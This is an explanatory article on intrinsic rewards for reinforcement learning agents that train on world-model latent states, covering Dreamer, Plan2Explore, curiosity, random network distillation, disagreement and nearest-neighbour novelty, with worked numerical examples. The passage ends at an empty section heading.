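# Intrinsic rewards for reinforcement learning agents that act on a world model's latent states

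## How an agent learns from a world model's latent states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of a numerical reward. The reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that it comes from outside the agent and measures how well the agent does a task. Examples are the score in a video game and the speed of a simulated robot. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own predictions, memory or behaviour, for instance the size of its error in predicting the next image. Designers use intrinsic rewards mainly to get an agent to explore, because it can't learn from a task's reward until it has come across that reward.

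Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. They choose actions from latent states, compact vectors that the world model computes to summarise what the agent has observed so far, and they do much of their training on sequences that the world model generates. When such an agent also computes its own reward, hardly anything in its training comes directly from the environment. Its exploration may still produce something useful for a task, or it may produce little besides a high intrinsic reward, depending on details of how the agent is designed.

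### Rewards, returns and policies

A reinforcement learning problem runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps the agent's current state to an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) once for every step of delay:

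return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot can either press a button for 7 points now or walk for two steps without reward and collect 10 points on the third. Walking has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so it is the better policy. With γ at 0.8, walking returns only 6.4, and pressing the button is better. The discount factor therefore determines how much later rewards count in training. DreamerV3, an agent used in much of the current research, sets γ to 0.997. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) express this as a discount horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or about 333 steps.

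An agent rarely has access to the full state of its environment. A robot with a camera receives an image, called an observation, which leaves out whatever is behind the robot and shows little of how fast things are moving. A policy needs an input that contains everything relevant to what happens next, so an agent that receives only images has to build a substitute for the state, called the latent state, from what it has seen so far. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) warn in a footnote to *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* that the model's latent states should not be confused with the true states of the environment, which remain unknown.

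### The 2018 World Models agent

Researchers were already pairing controllers with predictive networks around 1990. The modern version starts with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). A survey with the same title, *World Models* (2026), traces the development of world models from Ha and Schmidhuber's agent through the Dreamer agents to Genie, a model that generates interactive video environments.

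Their agent has three parts. The first, V, is a variational autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and learns by reconstructing the input from that layer's output. Its encoder compresses each video frame into a short vector, z. The second part, M, is a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector, h, from one step to the next. It updates h from the current z, h and action, and outputs a probability distribution for the next z. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves because a scene can often continue in more than one way. The third part, the controller C, is a single linear layer that computes the actions by multiplying z and h by a matrix of weights and adding a constant to each result.

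Ha and Schmidhuber first tried the agent on CarRacing, a game with a top-down view of a randomly generated track. They trained the parts one after another:

1. A random policy drove 10,000 episodes, and the researchers recorded the frames and actions.
2. V learned to compress the frames into vectors of 32 numbers.
3. M learned to predict the next z from the recorded actions and V's output.
4. C learned to drive, by an evolutionary method that tries many slightly different sets of weights and moves towards those with the highest total reward.

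Only the controller, C, had access to the reward. V and M learned to compress and predict without it. Nearly all the parameters were in those two networks, which had 4,348,547 and 422,368 respectively. C had only 867, because each of its three outputs (steering, acceleration and brake) was a weighted sum of 288 inputs plus a constant.

The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials. A controller that received only z scored 632 ± 251, wobbling and missing the track on sharp corners. With both z and h, the score was 906 ± 21, above both the threshold and the best earlier result on the public leaderboard, 838 ± 11. Part of the gap could come from the larger number of weights in a controller with more inputs. Ha and Schmidhuber also tested the z-only controller with an extra hidden layer, which raised its score to 788 ± 141. The extra capacity helped but did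 not make up for the missing memory. The h vector holds what M needs to predict the next frame, and this information was useful for driving even though M was not trained to drive.

Random driving produced good enough data here because the task is simple. In a harder environment, random actions never reach most of the places that matter, so a world model trained on the resulting data learns nothing about those places. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore proposed repeating the cycle of acting and retraining. They also suggested, but did not test, rewarding the agent for going where M predicts badly, so that it would collect the data M lacks.

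### Dreamer and the recurrent state-space model

Danijar Hafner and several co-workers made the repeated cycle standard. Their agents use a world model called the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for an agent called PlaNet. The RSSM splits the latent state into a deterministic part and a random part. The random part is there because a model with only deterministic transitions cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. The deterministic part helps the model retain information over many steps, which is difficult with random transitions alone.

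In the notation of the later papers, x is the observation, a the action, h the deterministic part and z the random part. Each step of the model involves three operations:

- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Posterior: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Prior: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The posterior is the model's distribution for z given the current image. The prior is its distribution for the same z without the image, from memory alone. During training on real data, the model computes both. In imagination, where there are no images, it has only the prior. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for finding failures in trained agents, relies on this to generate whole test episodes. The policy receives both h and z.

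These networks are trained together on several objectives. Separate networks learn to use h and z to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. Another term pulls the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. A weaker term pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to predict. If these last two terms are pushed too far, the latent states can become trivial to predict because they contain nothing about the image. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) prevent this by switching both terms off whenever they fall below a small fixed value.

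*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented the first Dreamer agent, which kept PlaNet's world model and changed how the agent derives its behaviour. Dreamer repeatedly trains the world model on experience stored in a replay buffer, trains a policy inside the world model, and then acts in the environment with that policy, adding the results to the buffer. Unlike the CarRacing agent, whose world model learned once from random driving, Dreamer keeps retraining its model on data that its own improving policy collects. The policy therefore determines what the world model can learn about, and an intrinsic reward acts mainly by influencing which data the policy collects.

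### Training on imagined sequences

PlaNet plans each action instead of using a policy network. At every step, it samples many candidate action sequences, scores them in the world model, refines the best ones and takes the first action of the resulting sequence. Dreamer instead trains an actor network and a critic network on latent states. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that the actor will get from a given latent state.

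An imagined sequence begins at a latent state that the model inferred from real, replayed images. At each of 15 steps, the actor picks an action, the memory updates, the prior supplies the next z, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. These steps take little compute because they involve no images. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the DreamerV2 paper, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) ran 2,500 such sequences in parallel on one graphics processor.

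Fifteen steps is not long. In the video game Minecraft, at 20 steps per second, it comes to three quarters of a second of play, and an experienced human needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic covers the rest. Training combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates in a quantity called the λ-return. With a flag c that is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends, the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, is:

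Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate, and R equals v at the last imagined step. When λ is 0, the formula uses one imagined reward and the critic's estimate of everything after it. When λ is 1, it uses every imagined reward and the critic's estimate only at the last step. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 both set λ to 0.95, close to the second case.

Suppose that, in the walking robot example, γ is 0.9, λ is 0.95, and imagination stops just before the step that earns 10 points. The critic correctly values the last state at 10, but values the state before it at 6 instead of 9. Working backwards, the λ-return of the middle state is 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 10) = 9, and that of the first state is 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 9), or about 7.97, close to the true value of 8.1. If λ were 0, the first state's return would depend entirely on the critic's wrong value for the middle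 state, and would be 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. An error in the critic's value for the last state, however, would affect the returns of all the earlier states.

The critic learns to predict the λ-returns, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise them. DreamerV3 also adds an entropy term, a small bonus for varying the actor's choices. Nothing else in the plain agent encourages exploration.

In Dreamer and DreamerV2, learning behaviour does not change the world model. Neural networks learn from gradients, which specify how much to change each weight to improve an objective. In the original Dreamer, the actor's gradients pass back through the world model's predictions, because the imagined rewards depend on imagined states, which depend on the actor's choices. These gradients don't alter the world model, since the agent holds it fixed while learning behaviour. Hafner and colleagues state that in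 DreamerV2, too, neither the actor's nor the critic's gradients affect the model's representations. The policy can therefore improve its score only by finding actions that score well in the existing model, not by changing the model.

The separation is not complete, because the reward predictor's gradients also shape the latent states. A world model that trains alongside a task therefore tends to keep information that matters for that task. In DreamerV3, some of the critic's value-prediction gradients reach the latent states too. Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of these gradients on 14 tasks by blocking either the reward and value gradients or the image-reconstruction gradients. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. This is encouraging for training a world model before the task is known, because reconstruction needs no reward.

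### The family in 2026

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same configuration on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. In Minecraft, the agent received one point for each of 12 milestones leading up to a diamond. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although the agent succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of that budget. This result is a baseline for the methods that follow, because the agent reached a distant goal using a world model, a small entropy term and rewards spaced along the route, without a curiosity reward.

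In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a two-billion-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They trained the transformer on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, froze it, and then trained the policy and value networks in imagination on the same kind of λ-return. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes without interacting with the game during training. This result is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's, because Dreamer 4 had to use raw mouse and keyboard actions, while DreamerV3 had simplified crafting commands. Dreamer 4 also collects no data of its own, so it does not have to decide how to explore.

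Research on agents that do collect their own data mostly uses DreamerV3 and related models. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers DreamerV3, a transformer version called TWISTER, and R2I, which uses a structured state-space network to hold longer memories. Robotics groups use the design to fly drones, as in *DiffDreamer* (2026) and in *Flying on Imagination* (2026), where the surroundings at test time differ from those in training. The largest comparison of intrinsic rewards so far, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), puts 24 of them into a common DreamerV3 framework.

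### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

An intrinsic reward can enter this machinery in two ways. In augmentation, the agent trains on a weighted sum:

r = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much exploration counts relative to the task, and a poor choice can let one overwhelm the other. In a game that gives 1 point every 100 steps, an intrinsic reward averaging 0.05 per step adds 5 points for each point of score when β is 1, so the agent mostly explores. When β is 0.01, it adds only 0.05 points, and the agent may hardly explore at all. DreamerV3's rescaling of large returns to a standard range doesn't fix this, because it shrinks both parts equally. The ratio also drifts during training. Sekar and colleagues point out that, with their intrinsic reward, places become less rewarding once the agent has visited them and the model has learned from the visit.

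An agent can train on the intrinsic reward alone, in place of the task reward. Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, does this while it explores, before it receives a task. Agents of this type usually have two policies that share one world model. The exploration policy trains on the intrinsic reward and gathers the data. The task policy trains on the task reward, and researchers score its performance.

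Zero-shot evaluation is one of two usual ways to score exploration. The agent receives the task's reward function but can't gather new experience for the task before it is tested. Plan2Explore uses the reward function to label the data it has already collected, fits a reward predictor to the labels, and trains a task policy in imagination before acting. A good result shows that the exploration data already covered what the task needed.

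Few-shot evaluation allows the agent a small amount of task-directed interaction, but the amount varies between papers. Plan2Explore explores for 1,000 episodes and then adapts over a handful. Keller and colleagues allow 200,000 steps for a simulated walker that explored in a standing task and then has to run, and 500,000 steps for Craftax, a simplified survival game with Minecraft-like crafting. They discard the old task policy, critic and reward predictor before adapting, so any head start must come from the world model and the stored data.

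Their agent also keeps the two rewards apart during exploration. Task-reward gradients change neither the world model nor the exploration policy, and the networks that compute the intrinsic reward send no gradients into the world model. An intrinsic reward can therefore influence the world model only through the experience the exploration policy collects, so any difference between two world models comes from where the agent went. Once few-shot adaptation starts, the task reward also trains the world model.

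### Three substitutions

An agent that trains this way uses a latent state in place of the observation, a world model in place of the environment, and a computed reward in place of the task. During training in imagination, the optimiser, which adjusts the policy to increase the return, works only with these substitutes. It therefore cannot distinguish gains that would carry over to the actual environment and task from gains that would not.

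If the latent state omits a detail that the task depends on, the policy cannot tell apart situations that differ only in that detail. The optimiser can then settle on behaviour that scores well on average across those situations but fails in some of them. This can happen because the training terms that make latent states predictable also push them to drop detail. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier agents needed weaker pressure to drop detail in games with simple graphics, where single pixels can matter.

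An optimiser can also steer imagined sequences into regions where the world model is wrong and predicts rewards that the environment would never give. This happened when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside their model of the shooting game VizDoom. Dreamer's loop offers some protection. If the policy pursues a reward that does not exist, it does so in the real environment too, and the next round of training corrects the model. Dreamer 4 has no such round, so Hafner and colleagues penalise its policy for straying far from an imitation of the human players. It is harder for the agent itself to detect the problem. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) used a maze with two altered rooms to test a method for judging when to distrust imagined sequences. The method raised an alarm in both rooms, while the unmodified DreamerV3 raised one in neither.

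An agent trained on a computed reward instead of the task's own reward can collect reward from something unrelated to the task, such as a screen of random noise that stays unpredictable no matter how much data the agent gathers.

The second and third substitutions interact. Visiting a region where the model is wrong is a mistake for an agent trained on a task reward, but it is the goal for an agent rewarded for its own uncertainty, because the data collected there help correct the model. But the agent also estimates that uncertainty with learned networks. In Keller and colleagues' setup, these networks learn from latent states inferred from real experience and then score latent states generated by the prior. An exploration policy can therefore find high intrinsic reward in a latent state that no real situation would produce.

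## How intrinsic rewards are computed on latent states

According to Schmidhuber (2010), the first system to reward an agent for its own prediction errors dates to 1990, long before Dreamer. Its world model was a recurrent network, and the controller's intrinsic reward was proportional to that network's errors. Many other intrinsic rewards have followed, and Keller and colleagues sort the 24 they compare into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions, entropy rewards on how thinly it has covered the state space, and competence rewards on how strongly its choices affect what happens next.

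### Curiosity in 1991 and 2018

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explained why rewarding prediction errors should work and where it fails. As the model learns about a place, its errors there shrink and so does the reward, so the controller moves on to places that the model still predicts badly. In an environment with randomness, however, some errors never shrink, and the controller keeps returning to the random parts for reward although the model learns nothing more from them.

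His remedy was to reward the change in the error instead of its size. The agent had a world model M and a second network, C, that learned to predict how large M's error would be for a given input. After each action, both networks learned from the result, and the agent received:

reward = error predicted by C before the update − error predicted by C after it

If C's prediction falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the reward is 0.1. For a coin toss, the prediction settles at a fixed value, so the reward settles at zero. Schmidhuber tested the agent in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and some deterministic. M's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. He did not report a comparison with the older prediction-error reward, so the experiment shows that directed exploration helped, but not how much of the benefit came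 from rewarding change.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the controller for going where their network M predicts badly. The reward would be M's training loss with its sign reversed. This loss is high when M gave a low probability to the frame that arrived. They also mentioned rewarding improvements in compression, which is closer to the 1991 idea, but did not test either suggestion.

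The proposal applied only to the actual environment because, during imagination, the world model M generates the next frame itself, so there is no independent outcome to compare with its prediction. Any method that trains an exploration policy in imagination has to solve this problem.

### Prediction error and the choice of features

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, give the general formula for a prediction-error reward:

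r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here x is the observation, a the action, and φ a network that turns an observation into a vector of features. The quantity, known as surprisal, is large when the agent's model gave a low probability to what happened. With natural logarithms, an outcome with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width centred on f(xₜ, aₜ), the logarithm reduces to a squared distance, apart from a scaling factor and a constant:

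r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

This reward leads an agent to places where it has spent little time and to places where events are complicated.

The features determine which errors count toward the reward. Burda and colleagues want them to be compact, to contain everything important about the observation, and to stay the same during training, because a changing reward is hard to learn from. No choice satisfies all three conditions. Raw pixels keep all the information and never change, but they are numerous and mostly irrelevant. The features of a network with fixed random weights also never change, but they may leave out something important. An autoencoder's features are compact and keep most of the information, but they change as the autoencoder trains. Dreamer's latent states have the same advantages and drawback as the autoencoder's features, because Dreamer also learns them by reconstructing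 images.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with rewarding pixel prediction error, using the example of an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. Pathak and colleagues want features that describe what the agent controls and what can affect it, and ignore the rest.

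Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or ICM, gets its features from an inverse dynamics model. This network receives the features of two consecutive observations and has to work out which action the agent took in between. Leaves don't help with that, so the features have no reason to include them. A second network, the forward model, receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features. With η as a scaling factor, the reward is the forward model's error:

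r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Inverse-dynamics features may omit things they are meant to capture. For example, a vehicle steered by another driver can hit the agent, but the features may leave it out because it may help little in inferring the agent's last action. Burda and colleagues list this as the main weakness of these features.

A Dreamer agent learns from imagined states, where there is no real outcome to compare with a prediction, so a prediction-error reward needs a substitute. For their curiosity baseline in Plan2Explore, Sekar and colleagues used a method close to the 2018 proposal. They took the world model's whole loss on real data as the reward and trained a separate network to predict that reward for imagined states. Keller and colleagues compute the error inside imagination. A small one-step predictor uses the current action and h, the deterministic part of the latent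 state, to predict the next h. The reward is the distance between this prediction and the next h that the world model generates.

The second approach measures how far the small predictor's output is from the world model's, not how far either is from the environment. Some of this error is permanent because the next h depends on z, the random part of the latent state, which the small predictor doesn't receive. The reward therefore stays high wherever the world model predicts several possible futures.

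### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The predictor has trained on few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The predictor lacks some necessary information, or is too simple for the task.
- Training has failed to find the best available predictor.

Only the first of these is a good reason to explore. The authors' method, RND, removes the second and third by changing what the agent predicts. A target network f receives fixed random weights at the start and never learns. A predictor network f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects, and the reward is its remaining error:

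r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but it is useful because it is a deterministic function of x and a predictor of similar design can reproduce it. The predictor's error therefore mostly measures how unfamiliar x is.

RND thus replaces an older kind of reward based on visit counts. In an environment with few states, an agent can record the number of visits n to each state and receive a reward of 1/n or 1/√n for another visit. This fails with camera images because almost every image is new, so every count is zero or one. To test whether RND's error could replace a count, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had lower error on new images of it.

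RND would fail under a perfect training method, which could find a predictor that copies the target on every possible input. The reward would then vanish even in places the agent had never visited. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary gradient training doesn't generalise that far. Even with a fixed target, a screen of static can keep generating reward because it keeps producing images on which the predictor has never trained.

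In Keller and colleagues' framework, the target and predictor networks take h as input instead of an image, and the target outputs 512 numbers. RND suits imagination well because it scores a single latent state and needs no later outcome.

### Learning progress with a slow copy

Learning progress, the 1991 idea, has no such difficulty with noise in principle, but it was long thought too expensive to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in the ICM paper that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. One of the rewards in Keller and colleagues' comparison, γ-Progress, uses a cheap approximation. The agent keeps a second copy of its next-state predictor, and at every update the copy's weights move 0.05% of the way towards the current weights. The copy therefore lags roughly 2,000 updates behind. The reward is:

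r = error of the slow copy − error of the current predictor

If the slow copy's error on a transition is 0.30 and the current predictor's is 0.10, the reward is 0.20. The reward is zero for a coin toss, where both errors are 0.25, and for a transition that both predict perfectly. It is negative for a transition on which the current predictor has become less accurate than the slow copy.

This measures the predictor's recent progress, whereas Schmidhuber's principle was based on the improvement expected from further practice. The distinction matters most for places the agent has never visited. Neither copy has trained there, so the difference between their errors gives little information about how much the predictor could learn.

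### Disagreement among several predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, adapted a method from active learning, the study of how a program should choose which examples to learn from. They trained five predictors on the same task. Each started from different random weights and learned from its own random resample of the agent's data. Where data are plentiful, the predictors give nearly the same answer. Where there are none, their answers differ, because nothing has corrected the differences they started with. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

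r = average over k of ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fₖ is the k-th predictor and f̄ the average of all of them.

Suppose five predictors output 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 for a transition that the agent has never tried. The mean is 0.46, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.452. Sekar and colleagues divide this sum by one less than the number of predictors, which gives a disagreement of 0.452 / 4 = 0.113. Once the agent has tried the transition many times and the outcome has always been 0.6, all five predict about 0.6 and the disagreement is close to zero.

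Now suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss, coded as 0 or 1. Predicting 0.5 gives the smallest average squared error, so with enough data all five predictors settle on 0.5 and their disagreement falls to zero. The squared error stays at 0.25 on every toss, because the outcome is always half a unit away from the prediction. If each predictor averaged its own resample of n tosses, the disagreement would be about 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after 10 tosses and 0.00025 after 1,000. An agent with a prediction-error reward could keep tossing the coin indefinitely, while one with a disagreement reward would soon earn more reward elsewhere.

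This argument assumes that the predictors have enough data and training to converge on the mean. Under the same assumption, it also applies to events that are merely too complicated to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a bunch of keys, where no network is likely to predict the position of each key.

The reward has to compare the predictions, not their errors, because predictions that disagree strongly can have errors of the same size. If the outcome is 0.5, for example, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 are both off by 0.3. Pathak and colleagues tried rewarding the variance of the errors instead, and it did significantly worse in Atari games.

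Disagreement also solves the problem of the missing outcome, because its formula contains the current state and the action but not the next state. An agent can therefore compute it for a transition that has never happened. Pathak and colleagues used this property to train a policy directly by gradient, since the reward is a known function of the action. They kept to short horizons because it was too difficult to predict many steps ahead, which Dreamer's world model was built to do.

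### Why disagreement approximates information gain

Plan2Explore applies disagreement to latent states, and Sekar and colleagues derive its reward from a more general principle: an agent should choose the action from which it expects to learn the most. Let s be the latent state, a the action and e the embedding of the next image, meaning the vector that the world model's image encoder will output for it. Let w be the unknown parameters of the best possible predictor. The expected information gain is the mutual information between e and w, which measures how much a look at e would narrow down w on average:

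I(e; w | s, a) = H(e | s, a) − H(e | w, s, a)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. H(e | s, a) is the agent's total uncertainty about the next embedding. H(e | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent had the best predictor. This is the aleatoric part, which comes from randomness. Subtracting it from the total leaves the epistemic part, which more data would remove.

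Neither entropy is easy to compute for a neural network, so the derivation simplifies them step by step:

1. Replace the unknown w with the K trained predictors, each with probability 1/K.
2. Treat each predictor's output as a bell curve with its own mean μₖ and the same fixed variance σ².
3. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so H(e | w, s, a) is now a constant and does not affect which action is best.
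4. What remains is H(e | s, a), the entropy of a mixture of K bell curves. It is largest when the curves overlap least, which happens when their means are far apart.
5. This entropy has no formula that is convenient to optimise, so use the variance of the means in its place.

The result is the reward that the exploration policy receives, with μ̄ as the average of the means:

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

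The last step is an approximation that gets worse as the means move apart. When they are close together compared with σ, the information gain is roughly their variance (with K as the divisor) divided by 2σ². For the five predictions above, with σ equal to 1, that is 0.0904 / 2, or about 0.045 nats. When the means are far apart, their variance can grow without limit, but the information gain from five equally likely predictors cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, because an observation can at most identify one of the five. A policy that maximises disagreement can therefore prefer a single transition with wildly different predictions to several transitions that would together provide more information.

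The fixed variance in step 2 also limits the reward, which measures only what the agent can learn about the average outcome, as Sekar and colleagues note. For example, the predictors make the same prediction for a machine that always outputs 0.5 and one that outputs 0 or 1 at random, so the agent gets no reward for learning to tell them apart. Also, w describes the small predictors, not the world model. Plan2Explore assumes that the world model needs data wherever the predictors do. This is plausible because both train on the same experience, but the derivation does not establish it.

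Other ensemble rewards are closer to information gain. MAX, which Keller and colleagues include, has each predictor output a full distribution and measures the divergence among these distributions. CIG addresses double counting within an imagined sequence. Because the predictors do not learn during imagination, they disagree as much on a second imagined visit to an uncertain place as on the first. CIG therefore rewards each step only for the disagreement it adds to that of earlier steps.

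### The Plan2Explore algorithm line by line

Plan2Explore uses five small predictors with two hidden layers each. They read the world model's recurrent state and the action, and predict the next image embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers. Sekar and colleagues multiply the disagreement by 10,000, which improved results in some environments. The exploration phase starts with four preparations:

1. Collect a few episodes with random actions and store them in a dataset D.
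2. Initialise the world model M.
3. Initialise the ensemble E, the five predictors.
4. Initialise the exploration policy and its critic.

The agent then repeats four operations for as long as it explores:

5. Train M on D.
6. Train E on D.
7. Train the exploration policy inside M's imagination, with the disagreement of E as the reward.
8. Run the exploration policy in the environment and add the new episodes to D.

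The ensemble E trains on the latest episodes before the policy trains on E's disagreement, so the places the agent visited in the last round have already lost some of their reward. The phase ends by returning D and M. It does not return the exploration policy or E, since their only purpose was to fill D with useful data.

The adaptation phase starts with M, D and a task's reward function. In the zero-shot procedure, the agent fits a reward predictor to D, trains a new task policy on imagined trajectories from M, and runs that policy in the environment to measure its score. For few-shot adaptation, the agent adds each new episode to D and repeats these steps.

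### Novelty before and after the visit

Most earlier agents computed novelty only after reaching a new state, then adjusted the policy to go there more often. Suppose a robot without a world model opens a drawer for the first time and receives a large reward because it predicted the result poorly. Training makes the policy more likely to open the drawer, but the predictor also trains on the drawer, so little of the reward is left by the time the policy opens it reliably. The robot has never opened the cupboard next to the drawer, so the cupboard has had no influence on the policy.

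Plan2Explore trains its policy on expected novelty. The world model starts from latent states that the agent has reached and generates sequences of possible next steps, including some that lead towards the cupboard. If the five predictors disagree about what follows, those sequences get a high reward, and the policy learns to approach the cupboard before the robot has opened it. Gradients pass from the disagreement back through the imagined states to the actions, so a reward several steps ahead can change the current action. The critic estimates rewards beyond the last imagined step, so those can influence the action too.

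To isolate the effect of planning further ahead, Sekar and colleagues built a version of Plan2Explore with the same disagreement reward but only one step of planning. This version could not plan to visit states more than one step from its stored experience, and it scored lower than Plan2Explore on most of the tasks where they tested both.

Expected novelty depends on how well the world model predicts the way to a new place. For example, if a robot is exploring a cupboard, the model has to predict correctly that reaching out will bring the robot's hand to the door. If that prediction is wrong, the policy will pursue novelty that the robot can't reach, until the failed attempts enter the dataset and correct the model. The model doesn't have to predict what is inside the cupboard, because disagreement about the contents creates the reward.

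### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Curiosity rewards fade wherever the agent predicts well, even in places it has rarely visited. A long, plain corridor is easy to predict after a few steps, so the agent gets little curiosity reward for walking to its end. An entropy reward is high at the end of the corridor because the agent has not been there. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the distribution of visited states, which means spreading visits as evenly as possible over all states.

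Estimating that distribution directly is hard when states have many dimensions. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) uses distances between states instead. If an agent has stored n points, and the k-th nearest neighbour of a point z lies at distance R, then a ball of radius R around z holds about k of the n points. The density near z is therefore roughly k / (n × the ball's volume). The volume is proportional to R to the power d, where d is the number of dimensions. Entropy is the average negative log density, so up to constants each point contributes d × log R, which is larger for points farther from their neighbours.

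Liu and Abbeel's method, Active Pre-Training or APT, averages over all k neighbours, which they found more stable than relying on the k-th one alone:

r(z) = log(c + (1/k) × Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖ᵈ)

The constant c, set to 1, keeps the logarithm from becoming extremely negative when the neighbours are very close. In one dimension, a point whose neighbours are 0.5 away on average gets a reward of log 1.5, or about 0.41, and a point whose neighbours are 5 away on average gets log 6, or about 1.79.

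APT's reward depends on distances between features, so it matters how those features are trained. APT uses contrastive learning. It alters each image twice, with small shifts and colour changes, and trains the encoder to place the two versions closer to each other than to other images. Keller and colleagues' version for Dreamer stores features of past latent states and compares each imagined state with its 16 nearest neighbours among them, but it trains the features to increase the distances between neighbours. Since larger distances give a higher reward, this training raises the reward itself, so results for this variant are weak evidence about the original APT. RE3, another entropy reward in their comparison, avoids this problem by measuring distances in a fixed random projection.

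The same calculation works on the hidden states of a language model. One experiment in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) scored each correct answer to a mathematics problem by its average distance to its 16 nearest neighbours among the 4,096 most recent correct answers. With this reward, the model averaged 47.4 on five mathematics tests. Standard training averaged 45.6, or 47.3 with four times as many steps. Replacing the distances with an RND reward raised the model's average to 48.9.

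### Never Give Up: novelty on two timescales

All the rewards so far shrink as the agent gains experience, and this can come too early. Suppose an agent has become familiar with a room but has never opened the door at its far end. Crossing the room no longer earns anything, so the agent may never reach the door. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, address this by multiplying novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole lifetime:

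r = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The episodic part uses a memory that starts empty in each episode and stores the features of every observation. It estimates how often the agent has already been in a similar state during the episode, and gives a reward of roughly one over the square root of that number:

r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σᵢ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + 0.001)

The sum runs over the nearest neighbours in memory. The similarity K is 1 for identical features and falls to about 0.001 at a typical neighbour distance. Ten identical neighbours give a sum of 10 and a reward of about 0.32, while ten neighbours at the typical distance give a sum of about 0.01 and a reward of about 9.9. The reward for returning to the same spot within an episode therefore drops at once, but the memory is empty at the start of the next episode, so crossing the room earns a reward again.

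The features f come from an inverse dynamics model, as in ICM. Without this model, an agent standing in a busy street could earn a high reward while doing nothing, because the images it sees would keep changing.

The lifetime factor α equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average. It is limited to between 1 and 5, so lifetime novelty can increase the episodic reward up to fivefold but never reduce it. As the whole environment becomes familiar, α approaches 1 and the episodic reward remains.

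An intrinsic reward that never disappears would keep distracting the agent from its task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore train one network to represent a range of policies with different weights β on the intrinsic reward. The policy with β = 0 maximizes only the task reward.

To adapt the method to Dreamer, Keller and colleagues compare each imagined state only with earlier states in the same 15-step imagined sequence. The policy therefore learns to avoid repeating itself within 15 steps, a much shorter span than an episode of the original agent.

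### Skills and empowerment

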